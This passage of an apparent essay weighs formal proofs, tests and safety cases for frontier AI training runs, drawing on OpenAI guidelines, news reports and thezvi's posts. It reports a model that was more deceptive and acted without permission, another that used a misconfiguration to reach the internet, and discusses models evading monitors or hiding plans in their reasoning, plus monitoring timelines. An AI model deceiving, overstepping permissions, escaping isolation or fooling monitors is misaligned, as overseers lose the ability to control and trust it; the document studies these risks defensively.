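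### Proof or experiments

A more serious objection is that alignment teams have limited time, and the largest uncertainty is about what networks learn. A recent case gives this some support. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead without permission. Neither problem looks like a coding error, and a proof of the reward formula probably wouldn't have prevented either.

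This objection is part of a wider disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can make the risks of AI very small by making the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but regards the standards Anthropic is aiming for as badly inadequate. If he is right, better engineering, including verification, won't be enough for much more capable systems.

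Alignment experiments depend on correct code. Suppose a team tests whether a new penalty reduces deception, but a bug leaves the penalty out of half the training runs. The team may abandon a good method because the measured effect is half what it should be. Spending a few days on a specification and random tests seems well worth it to avoid this. Twelve person-years of work on a proof like seL4's would be much harder to justify for a pipeline that might be obsolete before the proof was finished.

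It therefore makes sense for teams to start with specifications, guards and tests, and to prove that the system follows only a few stable rules that would be serious to break. The rule that a grader must not see the model's reasoning is a better candidate for proof than the reward formula, because the reasoning can leak through a single overlooked route that tests may never try.

The remaining worry is false confidence, since the dispute over libcrux showed how easily people can read "verified" as covering more than a proof does. A team can reduce this risk by naming the exact property, because "R never falls when r rises, for these inputs" is harder to misread than "the reward is verified". This won't help a manager who sees only a green tick, so whoever approves a training run also needs the list of trusted parts.

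### Safety cases

Safety cases, the structured arguments that OpenAI's training guidelines work towards, can combine such evidence. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested them as one way for developers to explain why an AI system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add to the usual definition that the system must be acceptably safe for a given context.

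In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to this training, not to deployment.

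Part of a safety case for a training run might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The code calculates the reward as specified | Proof and tests |
| The grader can't see the model's reasoning | Proof and run-time guards |
| The grader's scores match people's judgements | Experiments |
| The model can't reach the internet | Isolation and attempts to break it |
| Monitors would notice dangerous behaviour | Trials with known examples |

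A proof could make the first two claims very strong without improving the other three. The claims may also fail together. Suppose isolation fails in 1% of runs and monitoring misses 10% of dangerous behaviour. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.1% of runs. But if any model capable enough to escape can also evade the monitor, both fail in 1% of runs. Checking the two safeguards separately can't show which figure is closer.

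No program can reject a bad safety case the way a proof assistant rejects a bad proof, so OpenAI's guidelines give this job to people. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by the journalist 卜, describes the procedure. Someone from outside the training team looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw might invalidate the argument, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run at once. This resembles seL4's rule that a change can't enter the main version while it breaks a proof.

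Unlike a finished proof, monitoring uses resources continuously. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A fast-moving agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the safety case still depends on isolation.

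Isolation has failed too. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September after one used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and resumed training on October 1, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Later in October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Whenever the network configuration changes, software could check that no permitted route leads from a training machine to the internet. This check would be only as reliable as its description of the network, just as seL4's proofs depend on an accurate model of the hardware.

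OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November and that its new requirements were slowing releases. thezvi welcomed the September guidelines as far better than existing practice, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that an argument based on a list of risks may leave out the one that matters. A proof has a similar weakness, because it covers only the properties someone thought to specify.

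Outside assessors may find some of the gaps. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, but argues that they get less access than the company had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. A proof that graders never see the reasoning would help with the last question by ruling out one known reason for a model to hide its plans, but Apollo would still have to test whether the model hides them anyway.
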